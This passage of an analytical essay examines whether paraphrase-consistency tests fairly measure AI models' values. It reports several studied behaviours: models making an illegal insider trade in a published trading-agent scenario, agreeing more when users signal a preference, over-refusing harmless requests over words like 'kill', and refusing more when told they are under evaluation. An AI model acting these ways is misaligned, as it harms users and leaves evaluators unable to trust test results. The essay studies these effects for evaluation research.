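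A respondent can also accept "responsibility" and reject "should", though this combination takes more explaining. Someone might think the government has this responsibility but should wait, because a reform this year would provoke a backlash that left immigrants worse off. So neither "yes" entails the other, but respondents will more often have a reason to accept "should" and reject "responsibility". A model that gives this more common pair of answers may be responding to the difference in meaning. If a model gives the rarer pair and doesn't mention timing or competing duties, there is a stronger case that its answers are incoherent.

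A loaded noun can change how a question describes the people involved without changing the obligation. Suppose a model says yes to "May a government hire private contractors to guard an embassy?" and no to "May a government hire mercenaries to guard an embassy?", an invented pair. If "mercenary" merely adds contempt, as "cur" does in Frege's example, the model has no good reason to change its answer. But many people use "mercenary" to mean someone who fights for whoever pays most, which is a reasonable concern about an embassy guard. As with "lie" and "deceive", the changed answer alone doesn't show whether the model responded to the meaning or just to the word.

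Morally loaded verbs affect what people do as well as what they say. *The Power of Moral Words* (2019) describes experiments with a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has no say. The researchers described the choice with one of six verbs ("steal", "demand", "take", "give", "boost" or "donate") and found that loaded language affected people's decisions. In a second study, 221 people who made no decision rated how right or wrong it was to do, or not to do, what each verb described. A tester could have a model rate contractors and mercenaries in the same way. The ratings would measure how loaded each noun is for that model, but not whether the load is a reason to answer differently.

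Researchers can easily add a presupposition when they reverse a question. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) studies language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. One of its survey items is about the government "trying to reduce the difference in incomes" between the richest and poorest households, and the reversed item is about the government having to "stop trying" to do so. One can only stop something one is already doing, so the reversed item presupposes that the government is trying.

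As with the earlier question about government spying, someone who rejects the presupposition can look inconsistent. If she wants smaller income differences but believes the government does nothing about them, she will favor the original proposal and may well choose "neither favor nor oppose" for the reversed one. A third version in the same study, about whether the government "should be trying", avoids this problem because it makes sense whether or not the government already tries.

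### Not approving is not opposing

Reversing a question causes problems even when the question presupposes nothing. Testers like reversals because they catch respondents who always give the same answer. But someone who is neutral about surrogacy can consistently answer no to both "Do you approve of surrogacy?" and "Do you oppose surrogacy?"

| View of surrogacy | "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" |
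|---|---|---|
| In favor | Yes | No |
| Neutral | No | No |
| Against | No | Yes |

Logicians call approval and opposition contraries because a person cannot hold both toward the same thing at once but can hold neither. If a test asks whether someone approves of a policy and then whether they oppose it, "yes" to one question implies "no" to the other, but "no" does not imply "yes". Neutral respondents will answer "no" to both, so a tester who allows only "yes" or "no" and expects opposite answers will count them all as inconsistent.

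When two questions ask what the government "should" do, a respondent can answer no to both without contradiction, even if the verbs are exact opposites. Suppose that allowing a speech just means not forbidding it. Someone who thinks the government may do either will answer no to both "Should the government forbid the speech?" and "Should the government allow the speech?" Her answers are consistent because denying that the government ought to forbid the speech is weaker than claiming that it ought not to forbid it.

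*Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1986) proposes that the forbid/allow gap comes from indifferent respondents, who endorse neither forbidding nor allowing and so say no to whichever question they get. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation. It also fits Rugg's results, in which 54% said yes to forbidding the speeches and about 25% said yes to allowing them. If nobody would have said yes to both, the remaining respondents, about 21%, would have said no to both, which accounts for the gap. They would have had no preference, or none strong enough for a "yes".

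Neutrality doesn't explain every difference between opposite wordings. Kamoen and colleagues had Dutch readers judge texts on 13 pairs of opposites in twelve split-ballot experiments. For five pairs, readers were reliably more inclined to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one. For instance, they rated a text as 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven, when asked how *impersonal* it was than when asked how personal it was. The effect varied considerably between experiments, so a tester can't apply a standard correction for reversed wording.

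Other studies found the opposite tendency. In a 1967 study cited by Kamoen and colleagues, respondents were generally more likely to agree that advertising leads to better products than to disagree that it leads to poorer ones. Some people would therefore probably have agreed with both statements if they had seen both. Neutrality doesn't explain this, though it would be a good reason to reject both statements.

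### Do models lean towards yes or no?

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for its size in people and looked for it in five models released in 2024 and early 2025. He used nine classification tasks with legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. None tests values, which has the advantage that the questions have correct answers. Braun worded each question in five ways. For a contract clause, the neutral wording asked the model to choose between "valid" and "void". The others were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

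In English, the models chose the first option less often when it was the only one named. GPT-4o picked the second option in 1,265 of 3,394 neutral questions but gave the equivalent answer, "no", to 2,145 of the plain yes/no questions. People, by contrast, tend to choose an option more often when a question mentions it alone. Braun also reports more "no" answers under the "Do you disagree" wording for four of the five models, although "no" there means accepting the first option. He concluded that the models tend to answer "no" whichever view it expresses.

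Braun's conclusion about the "disagree" wording rests on a doubtful comparison. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral wording, but "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 1,390 times, which is far more than the 479 times it had chosen the second option but less than half of the 2,915 times it had chosen the first.

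A more direct check is to add up the "yes" answers under "agree" and "disagree". A model that answered by content would say yes to exactly one of the two for each question, so the total should be 3,394. Braun's English counts give these totals:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
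| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

Four of the five models said "yes" too often, and GPT-4o was close to the expected total. Llama-3.3-70B must have said "yes" to both wordings of at least 1,020 questions (30%). So on this pair of wordings, most of the models look more like acquiescent people than Braun's summary suggests. Random variation between runs shouldn't push the totals so far in one direction. Some models may have missed the "dis" in "disagree", which would be a misreading rather than a bias toward "yes", but random misreading would not explain the Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B counts.

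Whatever the cause, no difference in meaning justifies these answers, since a model cannot correctly both agree and disagree that the same clause is valid. A difference in meaning probably doesn't justify the shift between the neutral and the plain yes/no wording either, since the classification task is the same in both. That shift sometimes improved accuracy, which suggests that at least some models had been choosing the first option too readily in the neutral wording. Braun found no clear pattern across models in German and Polish. This might be expected if the effect depends on particular words and formats, but each of those languages had only one task.

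Newer models still have this problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests whether models can tell valid from invalid inferences about what is probable. It reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", and that current reasoning models are among those with extreme leanings. Its questions have correct answers, so a constant preference for one answer must again be a response to a token (the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a whole word) rather than to the question's meaning.

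Results from survey-style questions are harder to classify. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions that differed in ways known to sway human respondents, and the models generally did not reproduce the human pattern. To test for acquiescence, they reworded neutral questions to begin with phrases like "wouldn't you say". Braun objects that "yes" and "no" are ambiguous answers to such questions. The wording also hints at the answer the asker expects, so a model that changed its answer may have been responding to the hint, to the ambiguity or just to the word "wouldn't".

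The clearest case of models responding to tokens rather than meaning comes from personality tests. Moore and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shu and others in which changes to the end of a question, such as an added double space, had large effects on the answers of small models (13 billion parameters or fewer). A double space doesn't change what a question means, so it gives no reason to describe one's own character differently.

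A model's bias towards one answer also distorts consistency scores, and how it does so depends on the paraphrases the tester chose. Suppose a model says "yes" to nearly everything. If every paraphrase asks whether something is wrong, as in "Is it wrong to eat meat?", the model will get a nearly perfect score. If the tester also asks whether each thing is acceptable, the same model will seem to contradict itself on almost every topic.

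## How rewording changes the implied stakes and the asker's apparent purpose

In many tests of values, researchers give the model a short story instead of a single question and ask what it would do or who was in the wrong. The story also conveys how much someone stands to gain or lose, how certain the facts are, who is speaking and what the speaker wants. Rewording the story can change any of these even if the intended moral problem stays the same.

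### One insider tip in 36 wordings

In November 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and two coauthors published a scenario in which a language model works as a trading agent for a company close to bankruptcy. A colleague gives the model a secret tip about a coming deal, and trading on it would be illegal. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, an Aithos Foundation article dated November 26, 2025, Henselmans and Prinzhorn tested whether superficial changes to this prompt affect how often models make the trade.

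Aithos' full report, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, compared the original prompt with 36 variants. Some variants changed a name (of the AI agent, the manager, the company or the stock). Others changed the punctuation and layout, reworded sentences (sometimes with slightly different numbers), or rewrote the whole scenario. The researchers ran each variant 300 times on each of seven models at a temperature of 0.7.

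Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B hardly ever made the trade, whatever the wording. Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 each had 0% violations under one wording and between 70% and 88% under another. Sampling noise can't explain these differences. If a model had the same true rate under all 37 wordings, its highest and lowest results would typically be at most about 12 points apart. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* also reports a noise floor, measured by running the original prompt in six batches of 300, and the spread between those batches was far smaller.

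Henselmans and Prinzhorn infer that these models match linguistic patterns instead of applying an ethical rule. The inference assumes that all the variants describe the same dilemma. Aithos shares them only on request, to keep them out of the training data of future models. This is sensible, but it makes the assumption harder for outsiders to check. The report does print one excerpt in both versions, and the two differ in several ways:

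| Original | Rewrite | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "a reliable source" | "a contact" | How far to trust the tip |
| "a surprise merger announcement coming" | "will announce a major acquisition tomorrow" | The kind of deal, and the time left to act |
| "will skyrocket" | "should jump significantly" | The size and certainty of the gain |
| "us acting on insider information" | "acting on this kind of insider info" | Whether the colleague shares in the deed |
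| "based on public market data" | "Current analysis" | The contrast between public and inside information |

A reliable source who says that a stock will skyrocket offers a more promising trade than a contact who says that it should jump. The kind of deal may matter too. A takeover usually lifts the acquired company's share price, while the buyer's shares often stay flat or fall. A company that announces "a major acquisition" sounds like the buyer, so a trader who knows the market would expect a smaller gain from the rewritten tip. "Tomorrow" adds time pressure, but it also makes the trade riskier, because buying the day before an announcement looks suspicious. The rewrite also renames the AI agent from Alpha to Gekko, presumably after the financier in the film *Wall Street* who trades on inside information.

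These changes don't matter to a trader who would never break the law. But a trader who breaks the law whenever the profit is large enough could have stable, though bad, values and still take the original tip and turn down the rewritten one. The 2023 study had already found that the rate of insider trading depends on the pressure to perform, instructions about law-breaking and the chance of getting caught.

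Aithos reports no separate rate for this rewrite, but all four models that made the trade (Qwen3 is the fourth) did so more often under the original prompt than they did on average under the variants. One would expect this if the variants tended to weaken the tip, but one excerpt is not enough evidence that they did.

The effect of the company's name is much harder to explain by meaning. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in 77.3% of runs when it worked for WhiteStone Inc, the name in the original. The rate was 53.0% for Granite Capital, 43.0% for Meridian Partners and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. The name Phoenix might suggest that a firm near bankruptcy will recover, but that is no reason to break the law for it. I also doubt anyone could explain why the model should make the illegal trade 24 percentage points less often for Granite Capital than for WhiteStone, when both names refer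 to stone.

The rewrite in the table also moves the agent from WhiteStone to Granite Capital. So if Llama traded less often under that rewrite, the cause might be the weaker tip or the new name, since changing the name alone made a 24-point difference. Aithos found that changes of wording had larger effects than changes of names or formatting, and notes that they alter the most text. They also alter the most meaning, so their larger effects could be due to either. The headline range of 0% to 88% can't be used to distinguish the two either, because it depends only on the two most extreme wordings, and a single variant that changed the dilemma could widen it.

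In a follow-up, *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, Aithos considers two other explanations, the prompt's length and its closeness to the published text. The researchers generated 200 variants, split evenly between much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original, and ran each one 100 times. Llama 3.3 broke the law in over 85% of runs with the published prompt and in 1% with shorter ones. Claude Haiku 3 broke the law most often when the prompt was near the published length, and less often when it was much shorter or much longer. Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the law.

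Aithos suggests that the published prompt has become an "attractor" that reliably triggers the bad behavior in some models, but doesn't say why. Changes in meaning could explain part of the result. A much shorter version has to leave something out, and much of the scenario consists of reasons to trade. If the short versions said less about the looming bankruptcy, they lowered the stakes. This explanation fits the longer versions less well, because they can keep every pressure in the original. The drop in Claude Haiku 3's rate on those versions therefore looks more like a response to the text than to the dilemma.

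### Who tells the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried to change one thing at a time, whereas the insider-trading variants often changed several. They had the model Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 2,939 Reddit dilemmas in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, which deleted a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two were point-of-view rewrites, and six inserted a remark meant to sway the judge. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B together gave about 129,000 verdicts on the rewritten dilemmas.

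Besides the flip rates already mentioned (24.3% for point-of-view rewrites and 7.5% for surface edits), van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that 37.9% of the dilemmas were stable under surface edits but flipped under a change of viewpoint. This figure is less dramatic than it looks because each dilemma had eight chances to flip when the viewpoint changed (two rewrites, four models). If one flip is enough to count, even a 7.5% flip rate, the same as for surface edits, would lead 46% of dilemmas to flip at least once, assuming independent flips. The observed share was about 64% of the dilemmas that were stable under surface edits, which made up 59.0% of the total.

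There is still a gap to explain, and it matters whether the rewrites kept the meaning. In a first-person account, "My sister was rude to me" is one side's claim, and a reader may wonder what the sister would say. Rewritten as "The sister was rude to the main person", it sounds like an established fact. A careful judge might therefore discount the first version and accept the second, and so blame the narrator *less* often in the third person.

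Among the point-of-view flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, 1,852 went towards blame and 1,254 away from it. A model that hesitates to blame the person it is talking to would produce this pattern. Such a model would be reacting to who is asking rather than to new evidence about the events.

But those counts cover both rewrites, and only the third-person one changes the point of view. People who post on the forum already write in the first person, so the "first-person" rewrite keeps the narrator and removes the forum's slang. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" becomes "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" (AITA stands for "Am I the Asshole?", the name of the forum.) This rewrite flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person one. Most of the effect that van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute to point of view therefore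 occurs without a change of narrator.

The change in verdicts may come from the change in the question. Someone who knocks over a friend's vase by accident is at fault for breaking it, but few people would call her an asshole. If it takes less to be at fault than to be an asshole, a model that judges consistently should label more narrators "at fault" than "asshole", which would explain the drift towards blame. It wouldn't explain why verdicts that nobody was at fault also became more common.

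The judging instructions changed along with the stories. For the original posts, they named the forum and included its labels, such as "YTA" for "You're the Asshole". For the first-person rewrites, they used the phrase "ethical dilemma" and included labels such as "At_Fault". For the third-person rewrites, they included a third set of labels but still asked whether the main person "is the asshole". One passage of the paper says that all conditions received identical instructions, but elsewhere the paper describes and prints prompts tailored to each format.

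In another part of the study, the models judged unedited posts under slightly different instructions. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task, flipped 22.5%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 24.3%, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the posts so that each type of verdict was equally common, which gives fragile verdicts more weight than they have in the full collection. Still, the new labels and instructions could account for a good part of the point-of-view effect, and the design can't separate their effects from that of the new narrator.

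The third-person rewrites also change more than the grammar. Gemini was told to use neutral language and refer to everyone by role, which removes the narrator's tone and often the gender of the people involved. In one example, an ex gave the narrator an old gaming chair, and after the breakup he told the narrator to keep it. The rewritten excerpt, which may be abridged, calls the ex a "partner" and leaves out when he said this. The timing could easily affect who is entitled to the chair now.

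Some surface edits have the same problem. Gemini was free to delete a sentence if it gave only background, and in a dispute about body image it deleted the one in which the narrator, a 21-year-old woman, stated her height and weight. At least three of the four models changed their verdict. It's easy to see how a narrator's own weight could matter in a quarrel about bodies, for example if she had commented on someone else's. However, at least three models also changed their verdict when Gemini added that the weather "was unusually warm for the season" to a story about a relationship, and nobody could defend that flip by pointing to the weather. (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva picked these cases as illustrations, and among 2,939 dilemmas a few would turn up by chance.)

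Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas. Both judged that every rewrite preserved the core conflict, and 94 received an overall pass from both. But the reviewers also checked for unintended changes, and one found them in 19 rewrites and the other in 8. They disagreed about 25 rewrites, so only one was flagged by both reviewers and 26 were flagged by at least one.

The reviewers may have disagreed about what counts as a change, or each may have missed most of what the other noticed. Either way, "the core conflict is preserved" is a much looser standard than equivalence. The insider-trading excerpts in the table would meet it, since both are about whether to trade on a secret tip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede in their limitations section that a point-of-view rewrite can subtly alter agency, intent and social distance, and that these can be morally relevant.

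### Asking for a verdict, for support or for agreement

The same study includes an example of how a speaker's purpose can change while the events stay the same. A man's girlfriend gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure and gently tries to dissuade her. She is upset because she feels judged. He ends his post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models output the verdict that nobody is at fault.

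The edited version replaces his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and three of the four models now blame him. He is no longer asking whether his girlfriend has a point, because he has decided that she doesn't. Since she was complaining about being judged, his refusal to consider her complaint is arguably part of the offense. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the two versions factually identical, which is true in the sense that nobody in the story does anything new. They accept that such changes in verdict may be reasonable responses to added information, so they keep the inserted remarks separate from the surface edits and the point-of-view rewrites.

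The apparent purpose also changes when the tester leaves out the request for a verdict. Given a post with no instructions, the models mostly offered support and practical advice. They blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases with the usual instructions and in 9.2% without them. Another model sorted the free-text replies into verdicts and matched human raters on the exact category only about half the time, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain so large a drop. A friend who heard the tea story over dinner would probably also be gentler than a judge, so the low figure may reflect a different view of what the speaker wants rather than a different opinion of what he did.

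Phrases such as "isn't it?" and "don't you agree?" reveal a narrower purpose, to have the listener confirm something. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions in four ways: swapping in a synonym, swapping in an opposite, adding an agreement-seeking phrase, or adding a stronger one. Many models answered "yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and opposites caused particular trouble. Some of these tendencies were present before the models were trained as assistants, and that training didn't fully remove them. An earlier version of the work, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models* (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025), found that a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

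This seems to conflict with Braun's finding that models lean towards "no". It doesn't if we compare his yes/no wordings with one another and leave out the neutral wording. The table gives the share of "yes" answers to his 3,394 English questions:

| Model | "Is this clause valid?" | "Do you agree that …?" | "Don't you agree that …?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 67% | 75% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38% | 42% | 49% |
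| Gemma-2-27B | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37% | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 42% | 47% |

All five models answered "yes" more often with each step towards seeking agreement. The ambiguity that Braun sees in questions like "Don't you agree?" makes the last column weaker evidence, but the middle column shows the same tendency and doesn't have that ambiguity. In Polish, all five models also answered "yes" more often to "Don't you agree?" than to the plain question, while in German three of the five did so less often. The correct answers don't depend on what the asker hopes to hear, so the change of purpose gives the model no good reason to change its answer.

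### Why "right?" and "I've settled on it" have opposite effects

Newer models don't simply agree more when the user wants agreement. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. The neutral wording was "Is Luna the better choice?", and the other two were "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" He used each wording with both options (Luna and Willow, for example), so that a preference for one option would cancel out. The models had to reply "yes" or "no".

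Older models tended to agree slightly more often with "right?" than with the neutral question, while newer models agreed less often. The difference was +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and +7 for Claude 3 Haiku and −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. One could take this as good judgment, since a wise adviser becomes more cautious when someone seeks approval.

Parikh tested this reading with another way of stating a preference: "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Agreement rose by an average of 24 points compared with the neutral question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less with "right?" and 48 points more with "I've settled on it". Both phrasings reveal what the user prefers. Parikh argues that a model responding to that preference would treat them alike, so the newer models must be responding to the grammatical construction.

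An owner's preference is a large part of what makes one cat name better than another, so a model can sensibly approve of whichever name the owner has chosen. A tag such as "right?" reveals the same preference as "I've settled on it", but presses harder for a particular answer. A model might reasonably resist that pressure while respecting the choice, though it's hard to see why slight pressure should make Luna a worse name. Parikh acknowledges that his test can't distinguish a learned reaction to the tag from a judgment that happens to coincide with it.

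The "maybe?" version shows that a small tag can change the question. In 103 of the 106 models it drew more agreement than "right?", by 27 points on average. As Parikh points out, this is partly because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might Luna be the better choice?", and one can say yes to that about both Luna and Willow. He therefore repeated the test with "Should I go with Luna?" and its tagged versions, where the extra reading matters less, and the gap shrank to about 21 points.

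The untagged questions weren't equivalent either. Models said "yes" 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?" and 71% of the time to "Should I go with Luna?" Both names can be good enough to choose even though only one can be better. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by an average of 17 points when the second question was the baseline, 7 points when the first was, and only 1 point when the prompt named both options at the start. So a tester could report that the same models resist pressure strongly or hardly at all, depending on which of these three ordinary questions she treated as neutral.

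### When a word suggests a harmful purpose

Models also have to infer whether a request is innocent, and they often rely on its wording. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process speech, describes over-refusal as refusing to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Its example is a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running Python program. A model that refuses is reacting to the word "kill", which means the same as "stop" here but has a different connotation in almost every other context.

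*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) studies small open-weight models and finds harmless requests that they decline because of a single word. It recommends that safety tests control for vocabulary. The advice also applies to tests of values, because moral questions often contain words like "kill", "steal" and "abuse", and a paraphrase generator set to produce varied wording will sometimes add or remove one.

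In a test that allows only "yes" or "no", such refusals can be mistaken for moral opinions. Parikh had a human coder read 47 longer replies that began with "no", and the coder classed 24 of them as refusals or as "it depends". Parikh therefore drew conclusions only from the "yes" answers. A tester who compares "Is it wrong to put down a sick dog?" with "Is it wrong to kill a sick dog?" might see more "no" answers to the second and conclude that blunt language makes the model more accepting of killing the dog. Some of those answers could instead be refusals to discuss killing at all.

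The dog questions also show that not all such differences are errors. "Put down" suggests a vet and an injection, while "kill" leaves the method open and may make the asker seem angry. Models sometimes state such guesses about the asker when they refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models turn down harmful requests, found replies that mention the user's "strong urges" to hurt someone or imply that the user may be mentally ill. In these replies, the model treats the request as evidence about the person who made it. That evidence can be good if the person describes a plan, but a single word is rarely enough. In the Python case, the word "kill" is worthless as evidence because programmers use it every day.

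### Wording that looks like a test

A question can also make the asker look like a tester. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation awareness" to mean that a model's reasoning or answers depend on signs that someone is evaluating it. According to the paper, an outside evaluator declined to judge how well aligned one frontier model was, because the model had remarked too often that it was being tested and the evaluator no longer trusted the results.

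Researchers can test how suspecting an evaluation affects a model's answers by keeping the request fixed and changing only what the model is told about the request's purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) does this in six languages by placing a short note before each prompt. One note describes the conversation as a formal safety evaluation, and another describes it as ordinary use. With the evaluation note, four models refused harmful requests 13.8 percentage points more often and harmless requests 3.9 points more often.

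The request is the same in both conditions, so its wording can't explain these figures. The stakes don't explain them well either. A harmful request does less damage if it comes from a tester who will never act on the answer, which would be a reason to refuse less often. The extra refusals look more like an attempt to give the answer an evaluator would approve of.

Few paraphrases mention a test so explicitly. Hints should have a smaller effect than a plain statement, but they are common. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) categorizes the reasons models give for suspecting a test. A model may notice that the names in a prompt look made up, recognize a published benchmark, or infer from the content that someone is testing one of its abilities.

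A rewrite can accidentally make a prompt look like a test. Few people who wanted advice about an ex's gaming chair would call themselves "the main person", so the third-person rewrites of the Reddit posts may have looked more like test items than the slangy originals did. The required answer format can have the same effect. Parikh notes that a recent model might take a forced "yes" or "no" on a matter of taste as a sign that it is being evaluated, and respond to that. Every prompt in his study ended this way, so the format can't explain the differences between his versions, but it could explain differences in a paraphrase set where only some wordings demand one-word answers.

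Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily improve a model's behavior, either. The insider-trading prompt had been public since November 2023, and Aithos expected that safety training might have made models more careful with the exact published wording. The four models that made the trade, including Llama 3.3, did so more often with that wording than with the variants on average. If those models recognized the scenario, doing so didn't make them more careful.

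## When a changed answer to a changed wording is coherent

Psychologists have argued for over forty years about whether people who change their answer with the wording are irrational, and much of the argument is about one problem. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published it in 1981. Respondents imagine that a disease threatens to kill 600 people and choose between two programs against it. Some of them read these descriptions:

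- With Program A, 200 people will be saved.
- With Program B, there is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved.

The others read about deaths. With the certain program, 400 people will die, and with the gamble there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so both groups seem to face the same choice. Yet 72% of the people who read about lives saved chose the program with a certain outcome, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explained the difference with prospect theory, according to which people avoid risk when they see outcomes as gains and seek it when they see them as losses.

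They also drew a conclusion about rationality, because the result seems to violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, in the reference entry *Framing Effects*, quote a 1986 article in which Tversky and Kahneman called this principle an "essential condition" for any theory of rational choice. Premise 2 in the argument for consistency tests (that whoever holds stable values answers equivalent questions alike) applies the same principle to values. A good defence of the people who switch programs might therefore also defend a model that flips its answer.

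### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

David Mandel argued in 2014 that the two groups may not have faced the same choice. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400. In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least that many". If a friend asks whether you have ten dollars for a taxi, you can truthfully say yes with fifty in your wallet. So a reader may take the sentence to mean that at least 200 people will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will.

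This changes which program is better. The gamble saves 200 people on average (one third of 600), and its description accounts for everyone, so it leaves readers little to infer. The table shows an illustrative case in which a reader expects 100 more people to live than the "saved" wording mentions, or 100 more to die than the "die" wording mentions.

| How the reader takes the certain program | Expected survivors, certain program | Expected survivors, gamble | Better program |
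|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 200 saved, or exactly 400 dead | 200 | 200 | Neither |
| At least 200 saved | 300 | 200 | Certain program |
| At least 400 dead | 100 | 200 | Gamble |

Someone who only wants to save as many lives as possible should then pick the certain program under one wording and the gamble under the other, because her estimate of the survivors changes while her values stay the same. Replacing 100 with any other number above zero gives the same ranking.

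Mandel tested this by adding "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of his participants chose the certain program when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap shrank from 32 points to 16. But he had only about 38 people in each group, and the shrinkage was not statistically significant. In another experiment, the usual effect appeared among participants who took the number as a minimum and not among those who took it as exact. That fits his explanation well, although people who interpret numbers differently may also differ in other ways that affect their choice.

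Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect when the wording included "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In his two most recent years, with 250 participants, 63% chose the certain option when it was worded as saving 200 lives, and 25% chose it when it was worded as letting 400 people die. This 38-point gap is larger than the one Mandel found without the word.

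Chick, Reyna and Corbin replied to Mandel in another way, by teaching participants to fill in what a description left out, so that "200 saved" would also mean "400 not saved", and then showing them only part of the gamble. They were testing fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people often choose by the gist of the options and pay little attention to the numbers. In the wording about lives saved, the gist of the certain program is that some people live, and the gist of the gamble is that some people live or nobody does, so the theory predicts that people will prefer the certain program. In the wording about deaths, it predicts that they will prefer the gamble, because some people die under the certain program and possibly nobody dies under the gamble.

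The theory therefore predicts that the part of the gamble with a zero in it causes the effect. According to DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, the effect typically disappears when experimenters leave that part out and grows when they leave in nothing else. Mandel's reading does not easily explain this pattern in people who have learned to take 200 as exactly 200. (One could object that "some people live" itself means "some, and possibly all", in which case the gist theory needs a mild version of Mandel's reading after all.)

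Another way to remove the ambiguity is to describe both options completely, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Most earlier studies found that this eliminates the framing effect, which is good evidence for Mandel's view, or at least that what the standard wording leaves out matters. DeKay and Dou did find an effect with complete descriptions in 2024, but only 97 participants saw them. DeKay then found the effect again in a larger study of 1,697 American adults. He concludes that a one-sided ambiguity may be enough to produce a framing effect but does not seem to be necessary for one.

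So Mandel's reading probably explains some people's choices but not the whole effect. The dispute is about how people read the sentence, and everyone in it can accept that a person who reads the number as "at least" that many can switch programs without contradicting herself. A tester who counts a flip between two such wordings as an inconsistency is likewise assuming that the model took them to mean the same thing.

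### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

Suppose that two descriptions are logically equivalent and that everyone reads them that way. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that a hearer may still have a good reason to respond to them differently. Information leakage is the passing of relevant information through a speaker's choice between such descriptions. The argument has three premises:

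1. A speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions depends partly on what she believes about the thing she is describing.
2. A hearer can therefore infer something about the speaker's beliefs from the description she chose.
3. What the hearer infers bears on the decision he has to make.

If these claims are true, a hearer whose decision changes with the description is responding to evidence. In their later chapter *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie propose a weaker version of description invariance, which requires the same decision only when the descriptions are information equivalent. Two descriptions are information equivalent when the hearer can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

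A rational hearer can respond differently to sentences A and B even if they entail each other. The hearer learns that A only because somebody said "A", and the fact that somebody said "A" is not equivalent to the fact that somebody said "B". If an experimenter could put the knowledge that A directly into the hearer's head, the hearer would have to treat the two alike, since whatever follows from A also follows from B.

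To test whether speakers behave as the argument requires, Sher and McKenzie had participants roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had five white sides and one black side, and others had five black sides and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice so that either kind could produce the same results. When black came up three times out of six, 83% of the people with a mostly white die described the outcome by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with a mostly black die. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than expected.

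Hearers seem to pick up on this habit. In another experiment, participants had a full cup of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. After pouring, both cups were half full, so either one fit the request. But participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. They did not realize what the experiment was about, which suggests that people draw this inference without thinking about it.

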